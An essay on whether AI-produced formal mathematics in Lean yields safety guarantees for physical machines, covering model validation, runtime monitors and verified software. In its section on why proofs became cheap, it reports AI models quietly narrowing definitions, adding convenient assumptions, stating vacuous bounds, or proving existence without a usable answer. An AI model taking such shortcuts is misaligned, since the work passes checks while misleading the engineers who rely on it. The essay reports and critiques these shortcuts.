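People still review every contribution to Mathlib. On 24 September 2026, it had 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems. It had about 124,000 definitions earlier that year, when Commelin and other Lean users argued about its coverage, so the number of definitions grew by about a tenth within months.

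In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as Mathlib contains. A researcher gave them only occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular supporting theorem soon. About 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate, and Anthropic acknowledges that the proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

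Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days* reports that he thinks the result shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of symmetry. In 1985, Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* put the human proof at 15,000 pages.

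Other projects aim to build general libraries. Tau Ceti is a library built on Mathlib in which people write the plans and the reviewing rules, while AI systems write and review all the code. A sister project, Epsilon Eridani, works the same way and also builds on Physlib, according to the *TauCeti* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. *AutoformBot* (2026), from Meta, describes thousands of AI agents that turned 26 textbooks into a library of over 45,000 Lean declarations. Some of the textbooks cover analysis and probability, which physical models routinely use.

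Most of this growth has little to do with physical safety, and the additions that might help are much smaller.

### Additions that a physical model could use

Brownian motion was formalised first, at the end of 2025. Degenne and colleagues proved that a random process with the required properties exists, that its paths are continuous, and that it starts afresh at any fixed time, independently of what went before. They postponed the proof that it also starts afresh at a *random* time, such as the moment a drone reaches the edge of its corridor. They also left out the proof that Brownian motion is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its present value. The continuous-time drone proof relies on facts like these, and Coelho's separate library has since supplied most of what the proof needs.

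In February 2026, Yin and Kudryashov published their work on ordinary differential equations. Besides the existence and uniqueness of solutions over short times, they prove a version of Grönwall's inequality, which limits how far apart two approximate solutions can drift. If the curves start δ apart and their rates of change depart from the equation by at most ε in total, then after *t* seconds they are at most

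δe^(*Kt*) + (ε/*K*)(e^(*Kt*) − 1)

apart, where *K* measures how strongly the rate of change depends on the position. With *K* = 1 per second, δ = 0 and ε = 0.1 metres per second, the limit is 0.17 metres after one second but nearly 15 metres after five. An engineer could use this to allow for an imperfect model, but only over a short time and only after measuring ε.

Yin and Kudryashov were still working on the proof that the final position depends smoothly on the starting position. Engineers need this result to calculate how sensitive a system is to small disturbances.

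The third addition covers linear elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as the temperature inside an object that has finished warming up. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, 2026) proves that, under suitable conditions, such an equation has exactly one solution on any bounded region that is zero at the region's surface. It also proves that the solution is smooth inside the region if the material and the heat sources vary smoothly.

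A battery shows what this could do. Let *u* be the steady temperature above that of the coolant, which holds the battery's surface at *u* = 0. If the battery conducts heat equally well everywhere, with conductivity *k*, and produces heat at a rate *f* per cubic metre, then −*k*∇²*u* = *f*, where ∇²*u* adds up the curvature of *u* in the three directions. Suppose that *f* never exceeds *F* and that the battery fits between two parallel planes a distance *L* apart. Compare *u* with

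*v* = (*F*/2*k*)(*L*²/4 − *x*²),

where *x* is the distance from the plane halfway between them. This *v* is the temperature that a slab filling the whole gap would have if it produced heat at the full rate *F* everywhere. The difference *u* − *v* therefore behaves like the temperature of an object with no heat sources, and the maximum principle states that such an object is hottest at its surface. At the surface *u* is zero and *v* is not negative, so *u* ≤ *v* throughout, and the battery never gets hotter than *FL*²/(8*k*) above the coolant.

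With *F* = 10,000 watts per cubic metre, *L* = 10 centimetres and *k* = 1 watt per metre per degree, the limit is 12.5 degrees. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens's library contains several forms of the maximum principle, so a Lean proof of this bound should be feasible.

But batteries can produce more heat as they warm. If the heat output of a wide slab of this kind rises by 5% of its initial value for every degree, the centre settles about 26 degrees above the coolant, twice the proved limit. If the output rises by more than about 10% per degree, there is no steady temperature, and the battery keeps heating until something else changes. The general equation in the library has a term for heat output that depends on temperature, and the simplest existence theorem there requires that the output not rise with temperature. Reading that hypothesis gives an engineer a good reason to test whether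 the battery satisfies it. But if the engineer treats *f* as fixed and leaves the term out, Lean still accepts the proof.

The library also doesn't yet include results on how smooth a solution is right up to the surface, or two standard tools, Harnack's inequality and Schauder theory. Elliptic equations don't describe change over time, so a proof about how fast the battery heats up would need other theory.

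All three additions are useful but much smaller than the famous projects. The Fermat proof is roughly 5,000 times as long as Yin and Kudryashov's formalisation.

### Why proofs became cheap before definitions

When an AI system searches for a proof, Lean reliably accepts each attempt or reports an error, so the system can revise its work thousands of times without human supervision. There is no equivalent test for whether a definition captures the intended concept. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that code can still compile when a model defines a narrower version of the concept it was given or adds an assumption that makes later proofs easier. They find AI weaker at choosing definitions and organising libraries than at proving theorems, though it is improving at definitions.

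They describe two ways people come to trust a definition. One is review, which they call trust by authority, where someone other than the author reads the definition and judges it right. The other is trust by reuse, where a definition is less likely to be wrong if the theorems that should follow from it do, and the statements that should fail do fail.

Fast AI formalisation undermines the first kind of trust, because it produces huge amounts of code that hardly anyone has read. It may help with the second, since AI systems are good at writing tests, but the tests still have to be the right ones, as the mistyped formula for kinetic energy showed.

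Tau Ceti's developers describe AI-formalised definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy", but expect reuse to build trust as the library connects each definition to more of mathematics. The AI reviewers have hostile instructions to look for empty statements and for difficulties that an author has merely moved elsewhere.

The Fermat proof largely avoids the problem, because its final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A program confirmed that this statement matches the one already in Mathlib. Lean checked that the whole proof leads to this statement, so the theorem would still be true even if Claude had misdefined some object halfway through the 13 million lines, and nobody has to understand the definitions in between.

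A safety theorem is different because its statement includes the world model and the safety specification. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust every definition in that statement, and for a power grid there could be hundreds. So the speed of the Fermat project is a good guide to how fast AI can now prove things about a grid, but not to how fast anyone can write a description of it that engineers have reason to believe.

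Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens found the problem in their own library, which they wrote using Claude. Many of its theorems bound the size of a solution's derivatives by a constant times the size of the data, and the same constant has to work for every solution. In an early version, the Lean statements allowed a different constant for each solution, so the theorems limited nothing. Lean accepted both these statements and the corrected ones, and the authors noticed the mistake only when they reviewed the code. Tooby-Smith found the same confusion in the Higgs paper, and human readers found it in the quantum benchmark.

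AI systems can take another shortcut in applied mathematics. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan et al., 2026) observes that models often prove that a solution exists without finding it. Suppose a controller should choose the setting *x* that minimises ½*ax*² − *bx*, where *a* is positive. The best setting is *b*/*a*. A model can instead prove only that a best setting exists within a closed range, by citing the theorem that a continuous function on such a range has a minimum. The proof is correct, but the controller can't use it because it doesn't give the setting. The paper therefore requires the model to write down a formula for the answer before proving anything about it, and reports that this was difficult for the models of early 2026.

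A small number of people therefore still do much of the judging. Krippendorf and colleagues warn that the time authors save by using AI often becomes extra work for reviewers. Mathlib has long had a large backlog of proposed additions, and the Mathlib Initiative now pays people to review them. Physlib, which matters more for models of physical systems, has no such arrangement.

### Physics that drops out of the statement

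*FormalScience* shows that formal statements can lose much of the original content even when nearly all the other work is easy. All 200 of its physics problems compile with complete proofs, but when an AI judge compared each Lean statement with the original problem, it found that only 72% kept the logical content. The judge was a fairly small model, so the figure is rough, but the individual examples of lost content are clear.

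One of them is Gauss's law for gravity, which relates the total gravitational field passing through a closed surface to the mass inside. The textbook derivation starts from Poisson's equation, which links the gravitational potential at each point to the density of matter there. It adds up both sides over the region inside the surface, then uses the divergence theorem to turn the sum on the potential side into a total over the surface.

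In the Lean version, the total over the surface is a number *S*, the sum over the region is a number *V*₁, and the mass is a number *V*₂. The theorem assumes that *V*₁ = 4π*G* × *V*₂ and that *S* = *V*₁, where *G* is the gravitational constant. It concludes that *S* = 4π*G* × *V*₂. The first assumption stands in for Poisson's equation and the second for the divergence theorem, so the proof only has to substitute one equation into the other. The statement contains no surface, region or field, and it holds for any numbers that satisfy the two assumptions.

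Over three-quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs replace the physical objects with simpler ones. In one case, position and momentum become ordinary complex numbers, which can be multiplied in any order. Much of quantum mechanics follows from the fact that the order matters for position and momentum.

A supporter of the library side could fairly claim this as evidence. *FormalScience* attributes the problem to Mathlib's lack of direct support for vector calculus and for the usual notation of quantum mechanics. In September 2026, Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens found a related gap in Mathlib, which still had no general rule for integrating by parts over a region with a curved surface. That rule is close to the step that the Gauss example assumed, and here missing mathematics did weaken the result.

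Formalising the missing mathematics would make it possible to state the intended claim faithfully, but a statement that doesn't capture it would still compile and would still be easier to prove. Somebody would have to notice the difference. For a safety certificate, proving the wrong statement is probably worse than having no proof, because people may act on the certificate.

Formalisation sometimes made the physics clearer. In about a quarter of the problems, the Lean version included assumptions that the original had left out, such as that a quantity in a denominator isn't zero. This would help anyone checking the model, but only 2% of the problems gained such assumptions without also losing or changing something else.

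### A correct theorem about an impossible fluid

Even when a formal statement matches the intended equations exactly, the equations may not match the world. The most prominent proof of 2026 about a physical model shows this. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of liquids and gases, which are used in weather forecasting and aircraft design. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether these equations always have physically meaningful solutions (Freiberger, 2026, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*).

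On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a fluid that starts at rest and then speeds up without limit in a finite time, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. According to Forkast, 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The Lean version took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof and says it will not claim the Millennium Prize*. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes the Lean theorem as allowing a smooth external force to push the fluid and holding for every positive viscosity.

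Speed can grow without limit while energy stays limited, because the fast region can shrink. Energy grows with the square of the speed and with the moving volume. If the speed rises a thousandfold while the region becomes a hundred times narrower in every direction, the higher speed multiplies the energy by a million and the smaller volume divides it by a million, leaving it unchanged.

Ven Chandrasekaran of OpenAI, quoted by Forkast, notes that infinite speed is physically impossible, so the equations may fail to describe reality in some circumstances. One reason is that this version of the equations treats the fluid as incompressible, meaning that each parcel of fluid keeps its volume (*Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, 2026). That is a good approximation for water moving at a few metres per second, but it fails as the speed approaches that of sound, about 1,500 metres per second in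 water. In the example of the shrinking region, a patch of water 1 centimetre across that starts at 1 metre per second would be moving at 1,000 metres per second by the time it was a tenth of a millimetre across. By then the model no longer describes water, and the theorem is about what the equations do after that point.

The Lean proof makes the mathematical result about as certain as mathematics can be, but it adds no evidence that water could behave this way. A safety engineer who tried to prove from these equations alone that no smooth force can push a fluid above a certain speed would fail, because OpenAI's construction is a counterexample. A bigger library of formal mathematics couldn't fix this, because the problem lies in the model. The engineer would have to add something true about the real system, such as a limit on the forces or on the length of time.

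Scientific American calls the equations "fatally flawed", which seems too strong for engineering purposes. The theorem shows that certain forces produce the breakdown, and OpenAI's proof carefully constructs one such force. This does not establish a breakdown for air flowing over a wing, where engineers have decades of measurements to compare with their calculations.

### What has followed for physical systems

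In October 2026, Krippendorf and colleagues reviewed the state of formalised physics. The recent work they describe is mostly theoretical, including results in quantum information and a construction of the simplest kind of quantum field, which physicists formalised with AI coding assistants. The work closest to engineering includes earlier proofs about optical systems and a 2026 project that verified software for surface area calculations. None of their examples uses mathematics formalised in 2026 to guarantee the safety of a particular machine.

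Another result is less practical than it sounds. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* presents a complete Lean proof, roughly 10,000 lines long, about a standard model of a plasma, the hot charged gas inside a fusion reactor. The theorem states that a smooth steady plasma in this model must be in equilibrium, with the same bell-shaped spread of particle velocities everywhere. But the model leaves out the reactor's walls. Its plasma fills a box in which a particle that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite side. The plasma in a real reactor is also far hotter in the middle than at the edge.

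The proofs about cars and robots rely little on the new Lean mathematics. Qian and Platzer's Lean checker perhaps comes closest to connecting the two.

So the growth of formal mathematics in 2026 has led to few if any guarantees about physical systems in this published work. This is only weak evidence against the view that missing formal mathematics is the main obstacle. A review of physics could easily miss proofs by control engineers, and companies may not publish theirs. There may also have been too little time to use the new mathematics. The elliptic theory appeared in September and the more general version of Itô's formula by November, while a project to certify a real machine could easily take years.

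Those who think missing mathematics is the main obstacle can also object that most of the new formal mathematics was the wrong kind. AI companies chose famous theorems in number theory and group theory, which aren't needed to certify a power grid. This objection is largely right. The year's results show that the total amount of formal mathematics wasn't holding back safety proofs about physical systems. They are much weaker evidence about whether particular gaps in analysis and probability were, because AI systems have only begun to fill those gaps.

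The speed of the work is harder for the library side to explain away. Anthropic reports that a few agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised a well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days. A company that has a well-tested model and lacks only a textbook theorem can probably now get that theorem formalised in weeks. The missing theorem would still delay the certificate but would no longer be a reason to give up on it.

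Newly formalised pieces of mathematics don't always fit together. Partial differential equations need function spaces called Sobolev spaces, and Mathlib's version covers only functions on the whole of space, which doesn't suit an object with edges. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens therefore built their own version, independently of another Lean project that had already done so. An engineer who wanted to combine results from both would first have to prove that the definitions agree, and somebody would have to decide which one to keep.

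The other obstacle is that some of the mathematics doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's result shows that AI can now produce new theorems as well as formalise old ones, so this obstacle may shrink too. But developing Ammann's common language for discrete, continuous and random systems mainly requires finding the right definitions, the part of the work where Krippendorf and colleagues report that AI is weakest.

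A fairer test would take an already thoroughly measured system that lacks a safety proof only because a theorem is missing, and see whether a guarantee follows once the theorem is available. The drone in gusty air doesn't qualify, because the engineer would still have to measure the gusts.

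## How far mathematics can narrow the gap between model and reality

Engineers can't measure gusts exactly, but a safety proof doesn't need exact numbers. Ammann relies on this point in a reply to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and other critics, giving the example of a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees. If the real temperature stays below 50, a proof that uses only this limit also holds for the real system. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and usually much that the system never does.

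This kind of model doesn't need complete data about the system's starting state, which Dickson thought impossible to collect. But somebody still has to show that the bound contains everything the real system does, and the bound must be tight enough to prove something useful.

### Models that leave things open

The hospital with two supply lines needed a model that gives some probabilities and leaves others unspecified. For example, suppose a battery sits in a shed where long weather records show that the air reaches 35 degrees on 10% of days and 25 degrees on the rest. Using the battery heats it to between 10 and 20 degrees above the air temperature, and nobody knows how often each value occurs. The battery passes 50 degrees only if it heats by more than 15 degrees on a hot day. It would never pass 50 degrees if it always heated by 12 degrees, but would do so on 10% of days if it always heated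 by 18.

The model represents both possibilities, and every other pattern of heating in that range, as a set of probability distributions. Mathematicians call this approach imprecise probability. The verifier uses the worst distribution in the set, so the lowest limit it can certify is that the battery overheats on at most 10% of days.

A model that allows a wider range of possibilities is more likely to be correct but less useful. If the heating could be anything from 10 to 30 degrees, the battery might also pass 50 degrees on ordinary days. The verifier could then not rule out overheating every day.

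Ammann applies the idea to Dickson's hardest example, a new virus. Dickson thought that predicting its harm would require simulating a human body. Ammann replies that a guarantee against infection needs much less. Scientists would take every protein the virus can make and every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus through a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair could, the virus can't infect anyone. Here too the looser model has a drawback, because the check would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

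This makes the scientific problem much smaller but doesn't remove it. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 human ones, for example, there would be 50,000 pairs to check, and wrongly judging even one harmless could invalidate the guarantee. Only experiments can show how often a prediction method makes that mistake. Ammann accepts that the wider pandemic defence built on this check is too hard for now.

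Engineers can sometimes enforce a bound instead of discovering it. A fuse that cuts the current at 45 degrees could keep the battery below 50, and testing a fuse is easier than studying everything that might heat a battery. Engineers can't enforce bounds on conditions such as wind, though, so many bounds have to come from recordings.

### Fitting a model to recordings

A simple cart can illustrate how control engineers narrow the gap between model and reality. In the basic model, the cart moves exactly as far each second as its controller commands. The engineer adds a disturbance to the model, so that the cart may end each second up to *w* centimetres from where the basic model puts it. The engineer then records the real cart and sets *w* to the smallest value that covers the recorded errors. If the largest error in any second is 3 centimetres, *w* is 3.

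The last step is the proof itself, which runs as follows. Over ten seconds the errors can add up to at most 30 centimetres, so a cart whose planned path stays at least 50 centimetres from a wall for that long can't hit it. If a later recording contains an error of 6 centimetres, the allowance grows to 60 centimetres and the proof fails.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes the same steps for more complicated machines. The engineer inserts disturbances at several places in the equations. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds small ranges for these disturbances that still let the model reproduce every recording. The outputs that the model allows at a given moment, with these disturbances included, form its *reachable set*. If that set never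 overlaps the unsafe region, the model is safe.

This result holds for the real machine only if the reachable set contains everything the machine can do in every situation where anyone might operate it. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines this property but, because there are infinitely many such situations, replaces it with a weaker one that covers only the recorded situations. The paper also notes that if the sensors are noisy, the guarantee applies to the measured values, not the true ones.

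So one recording outside the reachable set refutes the model, but no number of recordings inside it can prove that a later one won't fall outside. Statistics can say something about the next recording, under a condition. The new situation must be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that the model then covers the new recording with an expected probability of at least

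1 − *p*/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of recordings and *p* is the number of quantities fitted to them. With six fitted quantities, six recordings guarantee only 14%. Reaching 99% takes 599 recordings, and getting the chance of a miss down to one in a million takes about six million. A proof can easily give a bound of one in a billion within a model, but recordings can hardly ever support that much confidence in the model itself.

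The same team tried the method on a car brake, using a test bench with one disc and pad. In each of eight tests, the brake slowed the disc from the equivalent of 100 km/h at the same commanded pressure. The temperature varied, and the surface was dry, wet or previously corroded. The team fitted a model to six of the tests, and its reachable sets also contained the other two.

Those two were fairly easy cases because in both, the disc was dry and started at between 25 and 50 degrees, as it did in one of the six. A dry test that started below 25 degrees would have been harder to predict. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each test, one number was 4.05 for that test, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for six of the other seven.

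Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are far too few for a useful guarantee. Even a coarse division of the operating conditions gives 96 combinations, and all eight tests used the same pressure command. If the manufacturer changes the brake, the guarantee does not apply until engineers make new recordings. In the meantime, they can widen the disturbance ranges, but they must use their judgement to decide how much.

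### A robot arm that became unstable

A model can cover a great many recordings and still be misleading, as an earlier experiment shows. In *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) recorded a six-jointed robot arm for 33 minutes and 20 seconds while it moved between random targets. The central computer read the joint positions every 4 milliseconds. They treated each reading as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. Consecutive tests overlap almost completely, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

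The researchers fitted six models of the joints' motion to the data. Some also included the software that estimates the joints' speeds, and some included the communication delay, which the researchers assumed to be one 4-millisecond cycle in each direction. Every model could cover all the recordings if its disturbances were large enough. For the first joint, the simplest model needed reachable sets about 15 times as large as those of the most complete one, by the researchers' measure.

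The researchers then used each model to choose a controller that would keep the arm as close as possible to its planned path, and ran each controller on the real arm. The controllers chosen using models without the delay reacted too strongly and made the arm unstable. For the first joint, the setting for how fast the controller responds was 100 with the simplest model and 19 with the fullest, compared with 20 when the researchers tuned it by hand.

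The delay can make a stable controller unstable. Suppose a controller corrects 1.5 times the current error at every step. An error of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and keeps shrinking. If each correction instead uses the error from one step earlier, an error that starts at 1 for two steps becomes −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and then about 3.6, and the swings keep growing. Recordings made with a gentle controller show little sign of this, because the delay hardly affects slow corrections.

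Liu and colleagues added the recordings from the unstable runs and tried again. For most joints, the models without the delay now needed such large disturbances that no controller could satisfy the limits on the motors. The model with both the delay and the speed estimates worked the first time. When the arm ran with the controller chosen using that model, none of the new data fell outside the model's reachable sets.

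So mathematics could predict the instability once the model included the delay, but nothing in the 497,880 tests made it necessary to include it. The researchers say that deciding to include it takes experience with the application. They also note that proofs of stability don't carry over from a model to the real system just because the model covers the system's outputs in this sense.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

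If recordings made in advance can't settle whether a model is sound, engineers can keep checking it during operation. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a runtime monitor from a model and prove that the model's safety carries over to the real system as long as the monitor is satisfied.

Their example is a water tank. Suppose it holds 100 litres, and water can flow in or out at up to 1 litre per second. A controller measures the amount of water *x* and sets the inflow *f* at least once every 4 seconds. The tank can't overflow before the next decision if

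*f* ≤ (100 − *x*)/4,

so at 98 litres the controller may add at most half a litre per second. The prover KeYmaera X can show that a tank run by this rule never overflows, provided that the amount of water changes only through the chosen flow.

To check that assumption, the monitor needs a test for whether the model allows the change from the previous measurement to the current one. KeYmaera X derives the test by rewriting this question until only arithmetic is left. It reduces the endless series of control decisions to a single one, solves the differential equation for the water, and replaces phrases like "there is a flow such that" with conditions on measured values. For the tank, the conditions are that the flow obeyed the rule, no more than 4 seconds passed, the amount of water was never negative, and the new amount equals the old one plus the flow times the elapsed time.

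Say the tank contains 98 litres and the controller adds 0.5 litres per second. After 2 seconds the model gives 99 litres. If the gauge reads 99.6, the last condition fails and the monitor can trigger a fallback, such as opening the drain, while there is still room in the tank. An alarm set at 100 litres would go off only once the tank was full.

Each successful test shows that the model could have made the same step as the machine. If every test so far has succeeded, the machine's whole history is a possible run of the model. The original proof shows that all such runs are safe, so the machine is safe at the latest measurement.

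Building the monitor for the tank requires very little formal mathematics from a library, just the rules of KeYmaera X's logic and a procedure for simplifying statements about real numbers. During operation, the monitor only compares numbers, with a margin for rounding errors.

Models with randomness would need more mathematics. If gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of any size is possible, so a monitor that rejects only impossible steps would never raise an alarm. A useful monitor would have to test whether a series of gusts was too improbable, and proving it reliable could require some of the probability theory that formal mathematics libraries have only recently gained.

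In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof from the model to the program that controls the machine, and tried the method on ordinary robot hardware. The proof still depends on the assumption that the physical model is accurate, which verified monitors check as the robot runs.

### Where monitoring fails

A monitor can detect a problem too late to prevent it. Suppose a pipe bursts just after the gauge reads 98 litres, adding 2 litres per second to the half litre per second set by the controller. Ten litres would enter before the next reading, so the tank would overflow before the monitor could detect the extra flow.

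Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is to test each decision in advance against a model that allows for some deviation. If the real inflow might exceed the chosen one by up to 0.25 litres per second, the controller at 98 litres may add only 0.25 instead of 0.5. Somebody has to supply that limit, and Mitsch and Platzer accept that no guarantee is possible without one. The limit is a claim about real pipes, much like the claims in the original model.

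Sometimes there is no safe fallback. The tank's drain removes at most 1 litre per second, so after the burst the water rises whatever the controller does. A car that detects ice only when it brakes may also have none.

The theorem also assumes that the monitor measures every quantity the model changes. The brake researchers, for example, had no sensor for friction and had to estimate it from pressure and torque. Sensors can also fail in ways that look normal. If the controller has set the flow to zero and the gauge is stuck, the gauge's constant reading matches the model while a leak fills the tank.

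A very strict monitor would constantly interrupt the machine, because real clocks drift and real sensors are noisy. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the expected errors to the model and prove safety again. Even with some tolerance, alarms can be frequent. In the more detailed of Ishii's two simulators, a monitor checking the model's assumptions would have had to intervene in nearly a quarter of the stretches that Autoware drove.

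### Whether a guarantee makes monitoring pointless

Ammann's reply mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. According to Ammann, this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that the contact model has no certified error bound, but suggests that a monitor could detect when the real ball departs from the model and switch to a backup controller.

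The robot's success doesn't show that its model is sound. A player can win most points with predictions that are usually right, but a guarantee has to cover the worst contact between ball and bat. A monitor would detect a bad prediction only after the ball had left the bat, too late to change that stroke, though in time for the next.

Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that he favoured monitoring, but that anyone who believed in the guarantee should see no use for monitoring. He also thought it absurd to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration.

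He would be right about monitoring if the guarantee were unconditional, but the one Mitsch and Platzer prove depends on the machine's behaviour matching the model, and the monitor checks whether it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also define their guarantees relative to a world model. On this reading, the monitor is part of the guarantee, because without it nobody would know when the proof had stopped applying.

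The objection still has some force because, after an alarm, the proof about the main controller no longer helps and safety depends on the backup. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps. Looking only a short way ahead keeps the uncertainty small. The cart's allowance is 6 centimetres after two seconds, compared with 30 after ten. But the backup needs a model too, and both proofs can fail together if ice weakens the emergency brakes as much as the ordinary ones.

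The robot arm is a partial demonstration. It is a real machine, and its best model was tight enough to design a working controller. But the model's bounds came from recordings, so nobody has shown that they contain everything the arm can do.

### Proofs about the analysis of measurements

The number a model needs usually has to be calculated from raw readings, and formal proof can check that calculation. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the surface-area project in Krippendorf and colleagues' review, did this in Lean for a common measurement in chemistry.

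Chemists estimate the surface area of a porous material from the amount of gas that sticks to it at different pressures, but the calculation can introduce large errors. When 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements, the largest area reported for some materials was more than five times the smallest.

The standard theory, named BET after its three inventors, treats the gas as forming layers on the surface. Let *p* be the pressure as a fraction of the pressure at which the gas condenses, and *n* the amount of gas that has stuck. If the theory is right, then

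*p*/(*n*(1 − *p*)) = 1/(*CM*) + ((*C* − 1)/(*CM*))*p*,

where *M* is the amount of gas in one complete layer and *C* measures how strongly the first layer sticks. Plotted against *p*, the left-hand side is a straight line. If the line starts at 0.001 and has a slope of 0.099, then *M* is 1/(0.001 + 0.099) = 10 and *C* is 100. The surface area follows from *M*. Real data lie on a straight line over only part of the pressure range, and the laboratories chose different parts.

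BETSI, a Python program, already makes this choice by trying every range and applying fixed rules. Ugwuanyi and colleagues wrote a version in Lean. They proved that the formula follows from the theory of layers, and that their version checks every possible range, fits the best line to each, and selects a range that satisfies the rules. The formal derivation needs a condition, missing from the original 1938 derivation, for the sums over infinitely many layers to converge.

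The Lean program's results matched BETSI's almost exactly on 18 of 19 data sets. On the other, the two areas differed by 0.03%, much less than the usual experimental error, and Ugwuanyi and colleagues couldn't find out why. Discrepancies in such programs can arise because the proofs concern exact real numbers, while a computer works with rounded ones.

An earlier version differed more from BETSI. It estimated values between data points with straight lines, while BETSI uses smooth curves, so the two programs sometimes chose different ranges. The theorems allowed both methods, so only a comparison with BETSI's results exposed the difference.

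The proofs also don't show that any real material fits the theory, which assumes, among other things, that all sites on the surface are alike. All 61 laboratories could run the verified program, get identical answers, and still be wrong about the material. Similar proofs would be worth having for the software that fits disturbance ranges to recordings, because a bug there could make a bound too small without anyone noticing.

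### What mathematics can take over from measurement

Mathematics can reduce testing. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that if each part of a machine has a model that contains its behaviour, the combined model contains the behaviour of the whole. This holds whether the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. If a machine has three parts, each available in four versions, engineers would need to model 12 parts instead of testing 64 combinations. The combined model is usually looser, though, than one fitted to the complete machine.

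The statistical version of this theorem assumes that each part was tested under the conditions it will face in the machine. The sensors in Mars Polar Lander's legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, so a test with the legs already unfolded would not have detected it.

Mathematics can also set limits on what happens between measurements. Suppose a car's braking rate changes by at most 0.1 metres per second squared for each degree of temperature. If engineers test it every 10 degrees, every temperature in the tested range is within 5 degrees of a test, so the braking rate is within 0.5 metres per second squared of a measured value. But the 0.1 limit is an assumption about roads and tyres, and it could be badly wrong at the temperature where a wet road freezes.

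Engineers can already use most of this mathematics. The theorems about combining models and covering new recordings have proofs on paper, and the fitting uses standard software. Formalising the theorems in Lean would protect against errors like the one in the Higgs paper, but engineers don't have to wait for it. Larger Lean libraries would probably help most with monitors for random systems and verified software for analysing data.

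However good the mathematics becomes, other parts of validation will still need measurements to establish how large the disturbances are, what conditions the machine will meet, and whether the sensors and the fallback work. The most informative measurements can also be the hardest to get. Liu and colleagues point out that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger both the robot and its operator.

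## How the answer differs for software, machines and people

How much measurement a proof needs depends partly on whether somebody built the object to match a model. Chip makers publish a description of what each instruction does, then design and test their processors to match it, so a programmer who proves something about code can rely on their work. Wind and people don't follow a published description, so proofs about them tend to need more measurement.

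### Software

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and which programs may communicate. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, always behaves as an abstract specification requires. The proof rules out crashes and many of the mistakes that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

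For software, the model is almost the same as the object. Klein and colleagues translated the C code itself into logic, whereas the drone engineer had to write an equation that only approximated the wind. In their 2009 proof, they still had to assume that everything beneath the code worked correctly, including the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code. A later project extended the proof to the machine code for one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

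Users still have to trust that the processor works correctly, and a Rowhammer attack breaks that assumption by flipping bits in memory. The proofs that programs are isolated from each other also leave out timing. If a processor fetches an item faster because another program has just used it, the speed reveals something about that program. In 2018, researchers showed that most modern processors leaked secrets in roughly this way.

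DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well such software resists attack. Its HACMS programme put seL4 and other verified components into vehicles, including a quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe in *The HACMS program* (2017) how professional testers who had the source code then tried to break in. On the helicopter, the testers started with full control of one compartment of the onboard computer, which ran software not needed for flight. They couldn't get out of that compartment to disturb anything else. Ammann cites HACMS as evidence that the method works in principle on real systems.

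The attacks also tested some of the proofs' assumptions. The testers could look for faults in the hardware or gaps in the specification, and their failure is some evidence that neither had an easily exploited flaw. This validation took fairly little effort, but it covered only security. A rotor blade could have broken without making the proofs incorrect.

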